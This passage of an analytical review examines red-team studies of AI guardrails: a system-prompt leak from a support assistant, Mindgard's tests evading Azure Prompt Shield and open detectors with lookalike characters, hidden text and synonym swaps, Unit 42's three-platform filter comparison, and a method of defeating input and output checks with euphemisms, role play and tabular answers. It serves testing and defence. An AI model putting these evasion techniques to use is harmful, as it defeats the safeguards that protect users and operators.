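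The seventh family's success rate was even less certain at the time of the first leak, because one success in two attempts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. The success proves that the leak can happen, which is what the client most needed to know, but measuring its rate takes a separate series with a fixed number of attempts. The overall rate across the engagement's more than 200 attempts can't replace that series, because after the first leak the testers had good reason to concentrate on the technique that worked. Using it more often would raise the overall rate even though the assistant hadn't changed.

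The tester has to judge how to group attacks into families. El Yadini could have counted the new technique among the older tricks for extracting instructions, some of which already used format. Under the same even split, the first leak would then have appeared as one success in 23 or 24 attempts rather than one in two. Blended requests already appear in two of the six families. Testers can limit this problem by defining the families before they start and marking any they add later. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend checking how accurately the judge recognises success for each attack method, because some methods produce more misleading answers than others.

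### The lab copy

To protect the client's confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer, MediFail Health. The assistant has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier, a system-prompt rule and four fictional staff procedures. The testers didn't know which model the client used, so the mock assistant runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. El Yadini says it is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds.

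Because of that limitation, a high success rate in a rebuilt lab could come from the model, the wording of the rule or the simplicity of the application. The copy isn't independent confirmation either, because the firm built it to reproduce the fault and gave it a backend that returns whatever the model writes. It does show that an assistant built from ordinary parts can leak this way without any bug in LangChain, which supports El Yadini's view that the framework isn't the cause.

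### Filtering the answer or withholding the data

In the summary, El Yadini claims that "filtering the output is the only fix that holds", because a system-prompt rule applies to the question and not the answer. This distinction is slightly overstated, since a developer can write a rule about answers, as NR Labs did. But the model may ignore that rule, and without an output filter nothing else checks the finished text.

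An output filter has an advantage over an input filter here, because users can word a request in countless ways but the client knows exactly what it wants to keep secret. It has a list of its agents and tools and the text of its procedures, so a program can search every answer for them. The client would probably have to build some of this itself, because a standard sensitive-information filter is unlikely to treat an agent's name as a secret.

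But such a search also depends on form. An attacker can ask for a table if the client blocks JSON, or for a translation if it blocks exact passages from a staff procedure. Some applications need the model to write JSON, and checking its structure doesn't solve the problem, because a confidential sentence in a permitted field passes. Eric (2026), in *輸出端防禦*, a Chinese-language tutorial for developers, notes that a structural check covers such things as whether the fields exist, have the right type and stay within a length limit.

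The filter also has to cover every way data can leave the application. Praetorian tested an assistant that could give only templated replies in chat, but extracted its system prompt through forms because the model still controlled the values it entered in them.

The client can avoid much of this by not giving the model the information in the first place. How far that is possible depends on what the model needs for its work:

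| Information that came out | Does the model that answers need it? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier's output | Usually not, because the application can act on it | Keep it in the application |
| Configuration of the other agents | Usually not, once the router has chosen an agent | Give each agent only its own instructions |
| Tool results | Only some of the fields | Remove the other fields before the model reads them |
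| Tool names and arguments | Yes, if it calls the tools | Assume that users will see them, and check permissions in the tool itself |
| Staff procedures | Sometimes | Write a version that customers may read |

Removing fields is ordinary programming. Another Chinese-language tutorial, *Day 17｜工具只回了一句錯誤訊息，Agent 就被騙了* (justin_log, 2026), shows how to do it in a LangChain agent. In its example, a tool fails and returns an error containing a database password and an internal file path. Before the model sees the result, the application checks the error's structure, looks for text that resembles instructions and removes unnecessary detail. It also keeps the raw error out of the logs, where a secret hidden from the model could otherwise remain.

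Withholding data from the model, like redacting a knowledge base, works whatever format an attacker asks for. It also limits the damage from other kinds of attack, since an agent can't reveal a password it has never had access to. Developers do leave such secrets exposed. When SRLabs assessed another AI agent, it obtained an administrator's username and password without logging in. The application stored both as environment variables.

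El Yadini's point goes too far if it means that filtering is the only lasting repair. After the medical-assistant test, Quarkslab put validating and encoding the model's output first, but also told the client to check whether each user had permission to open a shared conversation. El Yadini's point is more convincing for information the model needs to do its job. A support assistant may need a staff procedure to decide whether a customer's claim qualifies, and a version written for customers may leave out the thresholds the assistant has to apply. The client then has to either move that decision into ordinary software that returns only the result, or let the model read the procedure and rely on an output filter to catch what it repeats.

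## Mindgard's tests of Azure Prompt Shield and open detectors

Mindgard, a security company founded at Lancaster University, measured whether a detector still recognises an attack after a tester changes the attack's form. This is narrower and easier to repeat than the work of Kirk and Quarkslab, who attacked finished applications and looked for leaks.

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections this way. One was Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's managed filter for prompt attacks, which missed 72% of injections on average after the researchers altered their characters. But it also missed 41% of the unaltered injections, and the study didn't measure how many altered attacks would still work on a model. The researchers all work at Mindgard or the university, and Mindgard sells automated red-teaming, so it benefits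 when filters fail. But they report results for nearly every method and detector, so readers can check the averages.

### How the team tested the detectors

The team treated each detector as a classifier that labels text "attack" or "harmless". They submitted known attacks and recorded how many the detector caught. Then they altered the attacks with software and submitted them again. The study's attack success rate is the share of these altered attacks that the detector labelled harmless.

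Azure Prompt Shield is the only managed filter of the six. The others are open models that anyone can download: Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, Vijil's Prompt Injection and two versions of a detector from Protect AI. Meta's model has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Protect AI's have 184 million, while the models they protect usually have billions.

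The injections came from a public dataset with 650 attacks in its test portion. The team removed the jailbreaks, which left 476 injections, and took 78 jailbreaks from a separate open repository. They tested Nvidia's detector only on jailbreaks. They tested the second version of Protect AI's detector only on injections because Protect AI hadn't trained it to detect jailbreaks.

Twelve of the alteration methods change characters, for example by substituting lookalikes, adding marks or spaces, or hiding text in characters that a screen doesn't display. The other eight rank words by how much they influence the detector's classification, then try synonyms or misspellings for the most influential ones until the classification changes.

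Share of attacks that each detector missed:

| Detector | Injections, unaltered | Injections, characters changed | Injections, words changed | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, characters changed | Jailbreaks, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
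| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 74% |

Each figure for altered attacks is an average over the methods in that class. For word changes against NeMo Guard, the paper's text gives 65%, but its results for the eight methods average 74%.

### What the success rates count

The success rates include attacks that the detector missed even before they were altered. NeMo Guard missed 10 of the 78 jailbreaks in their original form, and it also missed 10 under each of three character methods. The paper lists a success rate of 12.82% for each of these methods, although they probably didn't help the jailbreaks evade the detector.

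Azure's miss rate on unaltered injections is also uncertain. The reported 41% fits a rate calculated over all 650 attacks in the dataset, including the 174 jailbreaks that the team removed. If Azure caught about 90% of those jailbreaks, as it did in the separate jailbreak set, it missed about 52% of the 476 injections. Word changes would then have added about 11 percentage points to the miss rate, not the 22 the table suggests. They added very little on jailbreaks, where Azure missed 8 of 78 originals and between 9 and 12 of the altered versions.

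Some alterations made attacks easier to detect. Protect AI v1 missed at least 227 of the 476 original injections (48%), a minimum that assumes it had missed every jailbreak the team removed. It missed only 9% when the injections were altered with either of two character methods. Odd formatting can evidently trigger the detector by itself. The team didn't alter any harmless messages, so the study can't show whether the detector would also block harmless text with odd formatting.

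A better measure would take the attacks that the detector caught before the change and count how many it misses afterward. It would count newly caught attacks separately, because the two effects can cancel out in a single rate.

The averages also don't show how widely results varied between methods. Azure missed all the jailbreaks under six character methods but only 8% under another. Protect AI v2's average of 20% comes mostly from two methods that hide text, which got every injection past it. An attacker can choose the method that works best, and for every detector in the study, at least one character method reached a 100% success rate.

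### Why a classifier is sensitive to form

A program called a tokeniser divides text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list before a classifier processes it. A common word such as "account" is often a single token. If someone changes one of its letters, the tokeniser may split the word into several unfamiliar fragments, or it may discard the change and recover the original word. Detectors with different tokenisers can therefore give different verdicts on the same altered text.

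Hidden text is an extreme case because, according to Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, the tokenisers removed it before classification. The classifier therefore had nothing harmful to detect, however well it was trained.

With most other character changes, the classifier does receive the altered text but may not have learned to interpret it. During training, a detector learns which token patterns tend to appear in attacks. If nearly all its examples use normal spelling, it may not recognize an attack from the fragments of an altered word. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the underlying model can often understand such text because it was trained on different data. They don't test this explanation by retraining a detector.

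The two versions of Protect AI's detector provide some indirect evidence that more varied training helps with altered spelling but can't restore text that the tokeniser has deleted. Both versions start from the same base model, so they presumably share a tokeniser, but their training differs. The average miss rate for character changes fell from 77% to 20% between versions, while the two hidden-text methods still succeeded every time. The provider has to decode or flag hidden characters before the tokeniser removes them.

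A detector that resists character changes can still fail on word changes. Protect AI v2 missed 68% of injections after word changes, while Meta's detector missed only 3%. Meta's detector did far worse than Protect AI v2 after character changes. A customer who tested only one type of change could easily choose the wrong detector.

### Testing without scores

The team could see confidence scores from the open detectors but only a verdict from Azure. This makes a large difference to the word-changing methods. If changing a word lowers a detector's confidence in "attack" from 98% to 80%, the tester knows the word matters, even though the verdict is the same. Azure would return "attack" both times, so the tester would learn almost nothing.

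To get around this, the team used Protect AI v2 as a stand-in. They ranked the words by their influence on its scores, changed them in that order and sent the results to Azure. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack developed on one model to work on another.

The stand-in raised the average success rate on injections from 63% to 70%. Seven of the eight methods improved, and the largest gain was about 10 percentage points. On jailbreaks, no method got more than 3 additional prompts out of 78 past Azure. The paper reports one of these gains as 33%, which is the relative increase from 9 missed jailbreaks to 12. The paper also gives two starting rates for one method on injections, 62.82% and 69.96%. The second equals the average of the new results, so it may be a copying error. The 63% average above uses the first.

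An open detector is therefore worth trying as a guide for testers who can't see a filter's scores. A black-box test that finds nothing is also weaker evidence that the filter is secure, because an attacker using an open detector as a stand-in might do somewhat better. Providers shouldn't rely on hidden scores to protect a filter, though hiding them seems to make attacks harder.

The gain may not hold with other detectors, because the team tested only one pair and doesn't know why the rankings transfer. They also assumed that an attacker could query the filter without limit. A stand-in detector helps choose which words to change, but the attacker still has to send the altered prompts to Azure, and a provider might notice many near-identical messages from one account. Customers testing their own filters may have an advantage, since some services give developers more detail than a verdict. Amazon's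 trace, for example, includes confidence levels.

### From a changed verdict to harm

The team placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but based the success rate only on the detectors' verdicts, so it measures the detectors alone.

The authors claim in the abstract that the alterations work while "maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the altered attacks remain effective. They are more cautious in the limitations section, where they say that they did their own checks of whether altered prompts still worked, but that more rigorous measurement is needed. They don't publish how many altered prompts GPT-4o-mini understood or how many it obeyed.

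In one of the study's examples, Azure blocked a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The software then changed the verb to its opposite, so the new version told the model to observe the rules, and Azure let it through. The study counts this as a successful evasion, but Azure was arguably correct to allow the new version.

Character changes are less likely to reverse the meaning, because most follow a fixed rule and a reader can undo them. However, the model may not undo them. If the model's tokeniser also discards hidden text, the attack passes the filter but has no effect on the model.

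A filter can miss far more altered attacks than plain ones even when fewer of the altered attacks succeed. In an invented example, a filter misses 10% of plain attacks and 70% of altered ones. The model complies with 40% of the plain attacks that reach it but only 5% of the altered ones, because it can't interpret most of them. With no output filter, 4% of the plain attacks succeed (10% × 40%), compared with 3.5% of the altered ones (70% × 5%).

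The study could have measured this by sending the original and altered prompts to GPT-4o-mini with the detector off and having someone grade the answers.

### Baselines and published prompts

Comparing altered attacks with the originals is informative only if the originals are well chosen. One of the paper's examples of an injection is a plain request for a fake news article. It asks for something objectionable but doesn't try to override the developer's instructions, so a prompt-attack filter could reasonably allow it and leave it to the content-moderation filter. Some of Azure's misses on the original prompts may reflect a similar difference over what counts as an injection.

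The same detector can also perform very differently on another set of attacks. Protect AI v2 caught 84% of the attacks in Mindgard's injection dataset. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025), an IBM comparison of 15 defences, it caught 22% of the malicious prompts in one collection and 55% in another. Many of those prompts were jailbreaks or direct harmful requests, which Protect AI v2 isn't designed to catch.

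*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) examined whether filters do better on published prompts than on new ones. Young gave ten open filter models 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new attacks use ordinary spelling and layout, and many present a harmful request as business or academic work, so the study tests a different weakness from the one Mindgard tested.

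Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the best model overall, classifying 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy fell least for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Part of the fall in these scores comes from the mix of prompts. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A permissive filter scores well on harmless prompts by letting them through, and the new set offers it few chances to do so. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B shows how large this effect can be:

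| Model | Public prompts, all | New prompts, all | Public prompts, harmful only | New prompts, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are ranges derived from Young's totals, because he doesn't report how each model did on the 10 harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard's apparent fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught a similarly low share of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's fall is real and about as large as Young reports.

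Sample size doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall either, because Young gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the 145 new prompts. Granite's fall of 6.5 points is within that margin. Results for individual types of attack are even less certain, because most of the new categories contain only 10 prompts.

Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, meaning that the filter's developers trained it on prompts that later appeared in the test. The filter could then recognise those prompts without being good at detecting attacks in general. He acknowledges he can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in style, and their author may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed.

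Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one new prompt asks a shop to accept a late return because of a death in the family. The shop may want its assistant to refuse, but a general safety filter has little reason to block the message. Young reports that the people labelling the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but the filters' developers might still have disagreed with them.

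The IBM team could control for this problem better because they trained some of the classifiers themselves and knew what was in the training data. Their best classifier caught 96% of held-out attacks from datasets it had trained on and 91% of attacks from datasets it had never seen. A second classifier's detection rate fell from 92% to 75%. Both drops are much smaller than Qwen3Guard's 57 points, so novelty alone may not explain Qwen3Guard's drop. However, IBM's unseen attacks had also been published, and were probably closer in style to the training data than Young's were. A cleaner test would use new prompts that match the public ones in style, subject and difficulty.

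Contamination could also distort Mindgard's results, since both of its datasets were public. A detector that had memorised an attack's original wording would catch the original but might miss the altered version. That miss would look like sensitivity to the attack's form, even though the detector had never learned to recognise that kind of attack. Meta's and Vijil's detectors caught at least 99% of the originals, which could reflect either memorisation or a learned ability to recognise such attacks.

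Filter-only tests are also difficult because Young's filters were themselves language models, whose accuracy can depend on the instructions that ask for a verdict. When he varied those instructions, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, though Qwen3Guard's barely changed. Two of the models answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. Testers should publish the instructions and say how they count answers that contain no verdict. Young didn't test commercial services, whose terms restrict this kind of testing, so his results aren't direct evidence about Azure.

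### Disclosure and later changes

Mindgard first noticed the problem on 20 February 2024. Its *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes an early test of two Microsoft filters, Prompt Shield and AI Text Moderation, in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. AI Text Moderation looks for hate speech and similar content. Four of the five character methods reduced Prompt Shield's detection of jailbreaks by 78% to 100%, and the fifth increased it. The seven word-changing methods reduced detection by 5% to 13%.

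The result for AI Text Moderation needs more caution. Mindgard reports 90% accuracy on the original text of 109 hateful posts and 891 harmless ones. If accuracy means the share of all posts classified correctly, a filter that allowed every post would have scored 89.1%.

The disclosures ran from March 2024 to April 2025:

| Detector | Mindgard's report | Disclosure closed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Text Moderation | 4 March 2024 | 18 June 2024 |
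| Azure Prompt Shield | 6 June 2024 | 18 June 2024 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 11 March 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
| NeMo Guard | 11 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 |
| Protect AI v1 and v2 | 12 March 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 14 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 |

The paper dates the Prompt Shield report to 4 March 2024, but Mindgard's earlier account gives that date for the AI Text Moderation report. Mindgard's formal advisory, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), confirms that the Prompt Shield report was made on 6 June. Microsoft rated the problem moderate and promised fixes. SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters* (2024) covered Mindgard's public announcement on 29 October. According to Mindgard, Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by then.

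Hackett and colleagues posted their paper on 15 April 2025 but don't say when they tested Azure. Their set-up includes GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so it is later than the original disclosure. They could have run the Azure tests before or after the October mitigations. If they ran them before, Microsoft had already improved the filter by the time they published the rates. If they ran them after, the mitigations left large gaps.

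On 28 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it was renaming its jailbreak detector and adding detection of indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive inside a document or web page (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). At its Build conference in 2025, Microsoft announced Spotlighting, which helps the filter distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Spotlighting is aimed at indirect attacks and may do little about altered characters in a user's own message.

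Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails*, dated December 2025, repeats the paper's results without retesting them. As with Kirk's technique, a retest would need new prompts as well as the old ones. New prompts are particularly important here because Mindgard has published its original and altered samples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so a provider can now train a detector on the exact attacks it used to miss.

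## Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms, layer by layer

Unit 42 tested the filters of three cloud platforms with a model behind them, whereas Mindgard tested detectors alone. It tried to measure the input and output filters separately. Two of the input filters blocked about nine in ten known attacks and the third blocked about half, but one of the two stricter filters also blocked 13% of harmless requests. The output filters are harder to judge because the model refused most of the attacks, leaving few harmful responses to catch.

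### The design

Unit 42 doesn't name the providers and calls them Platforms 1, 2 and 3. It used the same underlying model on all three, so differences in the results would come from the filters. It also turned on every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks, at the strictest setting available, to give each platform its best chance of catching the attacks.

The 1,000 harmless prompts came from four datasets, covering photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code. The testers added some that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about the history of the War on Drugs. The 123 attacks, each a single message, came from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The testers started with 300 and kept those that human reviewers had already judged successful.

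The testers finished before 10 March 2025, and a provider can change its filter at any time, so the figures describe the platforms as they were then. They also cover only one setting on each platform. The strictest setting on Platform 3 may be stricter than the strictest setting on Platform 1, which would explain part of the difference between their results. To compare the detectors themselves, a tester would run each one at several settings and measure how many attacks it catches for a given number of false positives.

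### What the input filters blocked

| | Attacks blocked, of 123 | 95% confidence interval | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 44–61% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02–0.6% |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 85–95% | 6 (0.6%) | 0.3–1.3% |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 87–96% | 131 (13.1%) | 11–15% |

Unit 42 gives the counts but no confidence intervals. The intervals here use Wilson's method, a standard formula that still works when a count is close to zero.

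Platform 1 clearly caught fewer attacks than the other two, and Platform 3 clearly blocked more harmless prompts. Nothing else in the table is firmly established. For example, Platforms 2 and 3 differ by two attacks caught out of 123, which could easily be chance.

The difference between Platform 1's one false positive and Platform 2's six is also weaker evidence that the filters differ than it looks. Every platform received the same prompts, so only the prompts that two platforms treated differently help compare them. The other two filters allowed the one harmless prompt that Platform 1 blocked, so Platforms 1 and 2 disagreed on seven harmless prompts. Platform 1 blocked one of these and Platform 2 blocked the other six. If both filters were equally prone to false positives, a split at least this uneven would still occur one time in eight.

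Unit 42 also makes a mistake in its count for Platform 1. It writes that the platform's input filter missed 51 attacks, but 123 minus the 65 caught is 58. If 51 is right, the filter caught 59%, still far below the other two platforms' filters.

Most of the attacks that got past the filters used role play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character. Role play accounts for 42 of the 51 misses that Unit 42 classifies for Platform 1, 10 of 11 for Platform 2 and 7 of 9 for Platform 3. These attacks change how a request is framed and can leave its spelling and layout alone, so a filter that decodes disguised text perfectly could still miss them.

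Platform 3's 131 false positives were concentrated too, with 95 on mathematics questions and 25 on requests to review code. A bank whose customers never ask for help with algebra might see a much lower rate than 13%, and a tutoring company a much higher one. The confidence intervals don't account for such differences, because they cover only the uncertainty from testing 1,000 prompts of this particular mix.

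### When attacks are rare

In the test, 11% of the prompts were attacks. A public chat assistant probably receives a much smaller share, so a prompt blocked there by the same filter is less likely to be an attack.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack and that the filters perform as they did in the test. A million requests then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless messages. Platform 2's input filter blocks about 911 of the attacks (91%) and 5,994 of the harmless messages (0.6%). The share of its blocks that are correct, known as precision, is:

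911 / (911 + 5,994) ≈ 13%

By the same calculation, about 35% of the messages Platform 1 blocks are harmful, compared with 0.7% for Platform 3. Platform 3 therefore blocks about 140 harmless messages for every harmful one.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, as in the test | 98% | 95% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 61% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |
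| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

Platform 1's 35% precision depends on the one harmless prompt its filter blocked out of 1,000. If the filter had blocked two, precision would be 21%, and if it had blocked none, 100%. Precision ranges from about 9% to 75% over the confidence interval for Platform 1's false positive rate. The range for Platform 2 is 7% to 25%, so it isn't certain which has the higher precision.

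A filter with low precision can still be useful, because a missed attack may harm the customer far more than an annoyed user does. A customer can compare two filters by counting how many more harmless messages the stricter one blocks for each extra attack it stops. Compared with Platform 1, Platform 2 stops about 382 more attacks in the million requests and blocks about 5,000 more harmless messages, or 13 for each extra attack. Many customers would accept that, but probably few would choose Platform 3 over Platform 2. Platform 3 stops about 16 more attacks, a difference that may be due to chance, and blocks about 125,000 more harmless messages, or 7,700 for each extra attack.

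A customer can measure precision in its own traffic by having staff read a random sample of blocked messages. Misses are much harder to find by sampling the allowed messages. In the example, roughly one in every 11,000 messages that Platform 2 allows is an attack, so staff would have to read about 110,000 of them to find ten. Testers therefore send their own attacks to measure misses.

Some customers can't read the messages at all, because of privacy rules or contracts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to how a filter performs in production, and propose having a second model judge whether each verdict is right. They tried this on three open filter models, using datasets that the second model had learned nothing about. The weakest filter was right 58% of the time on average, and the best version of the second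 model correctly judged 84% of that filter's verdicts. But the results varied widely between filters and datasets, and Faulkner and colleagues don't claim that the method is reliable everywhere.

### Newer comparisons

Later comparisons name the products, though none repeats Unit 42's design, and nobody outside can safely match them to its anonymous platforms.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sent 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets to four filters. Amazon's filter caught 743 of the 852 attacks (87%) and Microsoft's caught 715 (84%). DKnownAI Guard, which is sold by the company behind the study, caught the most, with 822 (96%). The company's reviewers also decided which prompts counted as attacks.

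All 1,018 prompts in this comparison came from collections of attacks, including the 166 that reviewers relabelled as harmless. Amazon's filter blocked 17 of these borderline cases (10%), Microsoft's blocked 24 (14%) and DKnownAI's blocked 16. Li and colleagues rank their own product, DKnownAI, first on this measure too, although it blocked only one fewer prompt than Amazon's. They rightly note that ordinary harmless messages would produce fewer false positives.

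*Poly-Guard* (2025) puts Amazon and Microsoft in the opposite order. On one set of harmless queries based on the EU's AI Act, it reports an average false positive rate of 0.2% for Azure Content Safety and 28% for Amazon's filter. Amazon's rate ranged from zero to 94% across 27 groups of queries. A product's false positive rate therefore depends on its settings and on what people ask, so a customer needs to measure it on its own users' messages.

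In its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, the consultancy Wavestone tested filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Google at their default settings. Each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks from an automated testing tool. In a separate test, Microsoft's filter blocked no legitimate prompts, but Wavestone doesn't say whether it tried 50 or 5,000. When the testers raised the sensitivity of the Amazon and Google filters, they caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

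Wavestone ranks the products by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught and therefore depends on the base rate of attacks. A third of Wavestone's prompts were malicious. On that mix, a filter that blocks everything would score 0.5, a mediocre but plausible result. With one attack in 1,000 requests, the same filter would score 0.002.

### Why the output filters caught so little

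Unit 42's main table lists the three platforms' output filters as blocking 2, 1 and 0 responses to the 123 attacks. It reports the first two as 1.6% and 0.8% "of all malicious trials", which makes the filters look almost completely ineffective.

The model refused 109 of the 123 attacks, although human reviewers had earlier judged all 109 successful. An output filter has nothing to block when the model refuses, so the right denominator is 14, the number of attacks that produced answers the filter needed to stop.

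A second set of figures, from a test with the input filters switched off, counts those 14 answers:

| | Model refused | Output filter blocked | Harmful answer reached the user | Share of harmful answers blocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 | 64% | 39–84% |
| Platform 2 | 109 | 13 | 1 | 93% | 69–99% |
| Platform 3 | 109 | 8 | 6 | 57% | 33–79% |

Each row adds up to 123, so these figures are consistent with each other, but they conflict with the 2, 1 and 0 in the main table. Unit 42 says both sets of figures come from tests with only the output filters on, and it doesn't explain the difference.

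All the numbers would fit if the input filters were on when the testers counted the 2, 1 and 0 harmful answers that the output filters blocked. The input filters would then have removed most of the 14 dangerous prompts before the model saw them. On Platform 1, Unit 42 reports that five of the attacks that got past the input filter ended in harmful content. With the two answers that the output filter blocked, that makes seven harmful answers. On Platform 2, one harmful answer would have reached the output filter, which blocked it, and on Platform 3 none would have.

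If this reading of the tables is right, Platform 1's two filters tended to miss the same attacks. The output filter caught only two of the seven harmful answers whose prompts had passed the input filter, but all seven of those whose prompts the input filter would have blocked. A customer who tested the output filter alone would record a catch rate of 64%, while with both filters running it would catch only 29% of the harmful answers that reached it. Role play is a plausible cause, since most of the attacks that got past the output filter used it, and a story can disguise an answer as well as a question. But the reading is uncertain and covers only 14 answers, so the pattern needs a proper test before it can be treated as a finding.

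The sample is also too small to rank the output filters. Platform 2 missed one answer, to a prompt without role play, and Platform 3 missed six, all to prompts with role play, so the two lists don't overlap. If the model answered the same 14 prompts on both platforms, the filters disagreed on seven answers, split one to six, and chance would again produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

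The model's refusals were a strong first line of defence, as Unit 42 says, but they also hide weaknesses in the output filter that a customer may discover only after changing models. Suppose a bank on Platform 3 moves to a cheaper model that refuses only half of the 123 attacks. About 62 harmful answers now reach the output filter. If the unchanged filter still misses 43% of them, about 27 reach users, compared with six before.

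### Testing an output filter directly

To measure an output filter, a tester needs many harmful answers, and a model that refuses most attacks is a poor source of them. A better test could run as follows:

1. Collect answers from a model that seldom refuses, along with harmless answers on the same subjects.
2. Have people label each answer as harmful or harmless without seeing the filter's verdict.
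3. Send every answer to the output filter by itself and record the result.
4. Report the share of harmful answers it caught and the share of harmless ones it blocked, and repeat the first figure for answers whose prompts had passed the input filter.

If a filter catches 90% of 300 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 93%, which is narrow enough to tell a good filter from a mediocre one. The last step matters because, as on Platform 1, the answers that reach it may be the hardest to recognise.

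The cloud services make the third step fairly easy. Amazon's ApplyGuardrail call can check a model's answers as well as a user's requests, and customers can use it with other companies' models. Microsoft's 2024 documentation lists an "annotate only" mode, which returns the filter's result without blocking anything, though customers need approval to use it.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) use nearly this design in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a model that returns a probability instead of text, and they used it as both the input and output filter for a small open model from Alibaba. They saved one answer to each of 970 prompts and had Jev score all 774 answers that weren't refusals, including those whose prompts the input filter would have blocked. They could then use the saved scores to work out the result of any combination of settings without running the model again.

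They also assign each prompt to exactly one of four outcomes: the input filter blocked it, the model refused it, the output filter blocked the answer, or the user received an answer. The four counts have to add up to the total, so a reader would notice if a number like Unit 42's 51 were wrong.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's small model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73%), but not all of those answers were harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of them and judged six safe. When the output filter checked only the answers to borderline prompts, it blocked 13 of 79, and six of those 13 were harmless. The researchers had given the filter each answer without the question, which may have made some answers harder to judge.

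Other researchers have also started to report results for each layer separately. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) calculates its output detection rate only on confirmed jailbreaks that the input check missed. *TRACE* (2026) reports separate error rates for 18 filter models on prompts, final answers and the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering.

### Inferring the weak layer from outside

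Unit 42 could switch filters on and off because it was a customer of the platforms. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to locate failures without that access. They sent 3,312 test messages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the ordinary APIs and inferred from the answers which defence had failed.

Their Four-Checkpoint Framework classifies a system's defences by whether they check the request or the answer, and whether they look for suspicious words or judge the purpose behind them. The researchers designed 13 techniques, each meant to defeat one of the four resulting checkpoints, and applied them to 81 plainly harmful requests. For example, they altered spelling or used euphemisms to get past the word-level input check, and asked for answers in technical or tabular layouts with milder vocabulary to get past the word-level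 output check.

A language model graded each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). Level 1 means that the answer refused but revealed some details, and level 2 that it supplied most of what the user asked for. On a binary count, in which only level 3 is a success, 22.6% of the tests succeeded. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju prefer a weighted attack success rate, which gives each answer a third of a point per level and takes the average. About 7% of answers were at level 1 and 41.7% at level 2, so the weighted rate is:

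(7% × 1/3) + (41.7% × 2/3) + (22.6% × 1) ≈ 52.7%

The weighted rate helps by including partial answers that a strict binary count leaves out, such as one that begins with a refusal and then explains most of the method. But systems that pose different risks can get the same score, so 52.7% doesn't mean that about half of the attacks worked. A system would score 67% if it gave every attacker most of the information, or if it fully obeyed two attackers in three and refused the third.

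Almost all of the gap between 22.6% and 52.7% comes from level 2, whose two-thirds weight is a choice. Counting both levels 2 and 3 as successes would give a binary rate of 64.3% for the same answers. The headline claim that binary scoring understates the danger by a factor of 2.3 therefore holds only when level 3 alone counts as a success.

Weighted success rates by the checkpoint that the techniques targeted:

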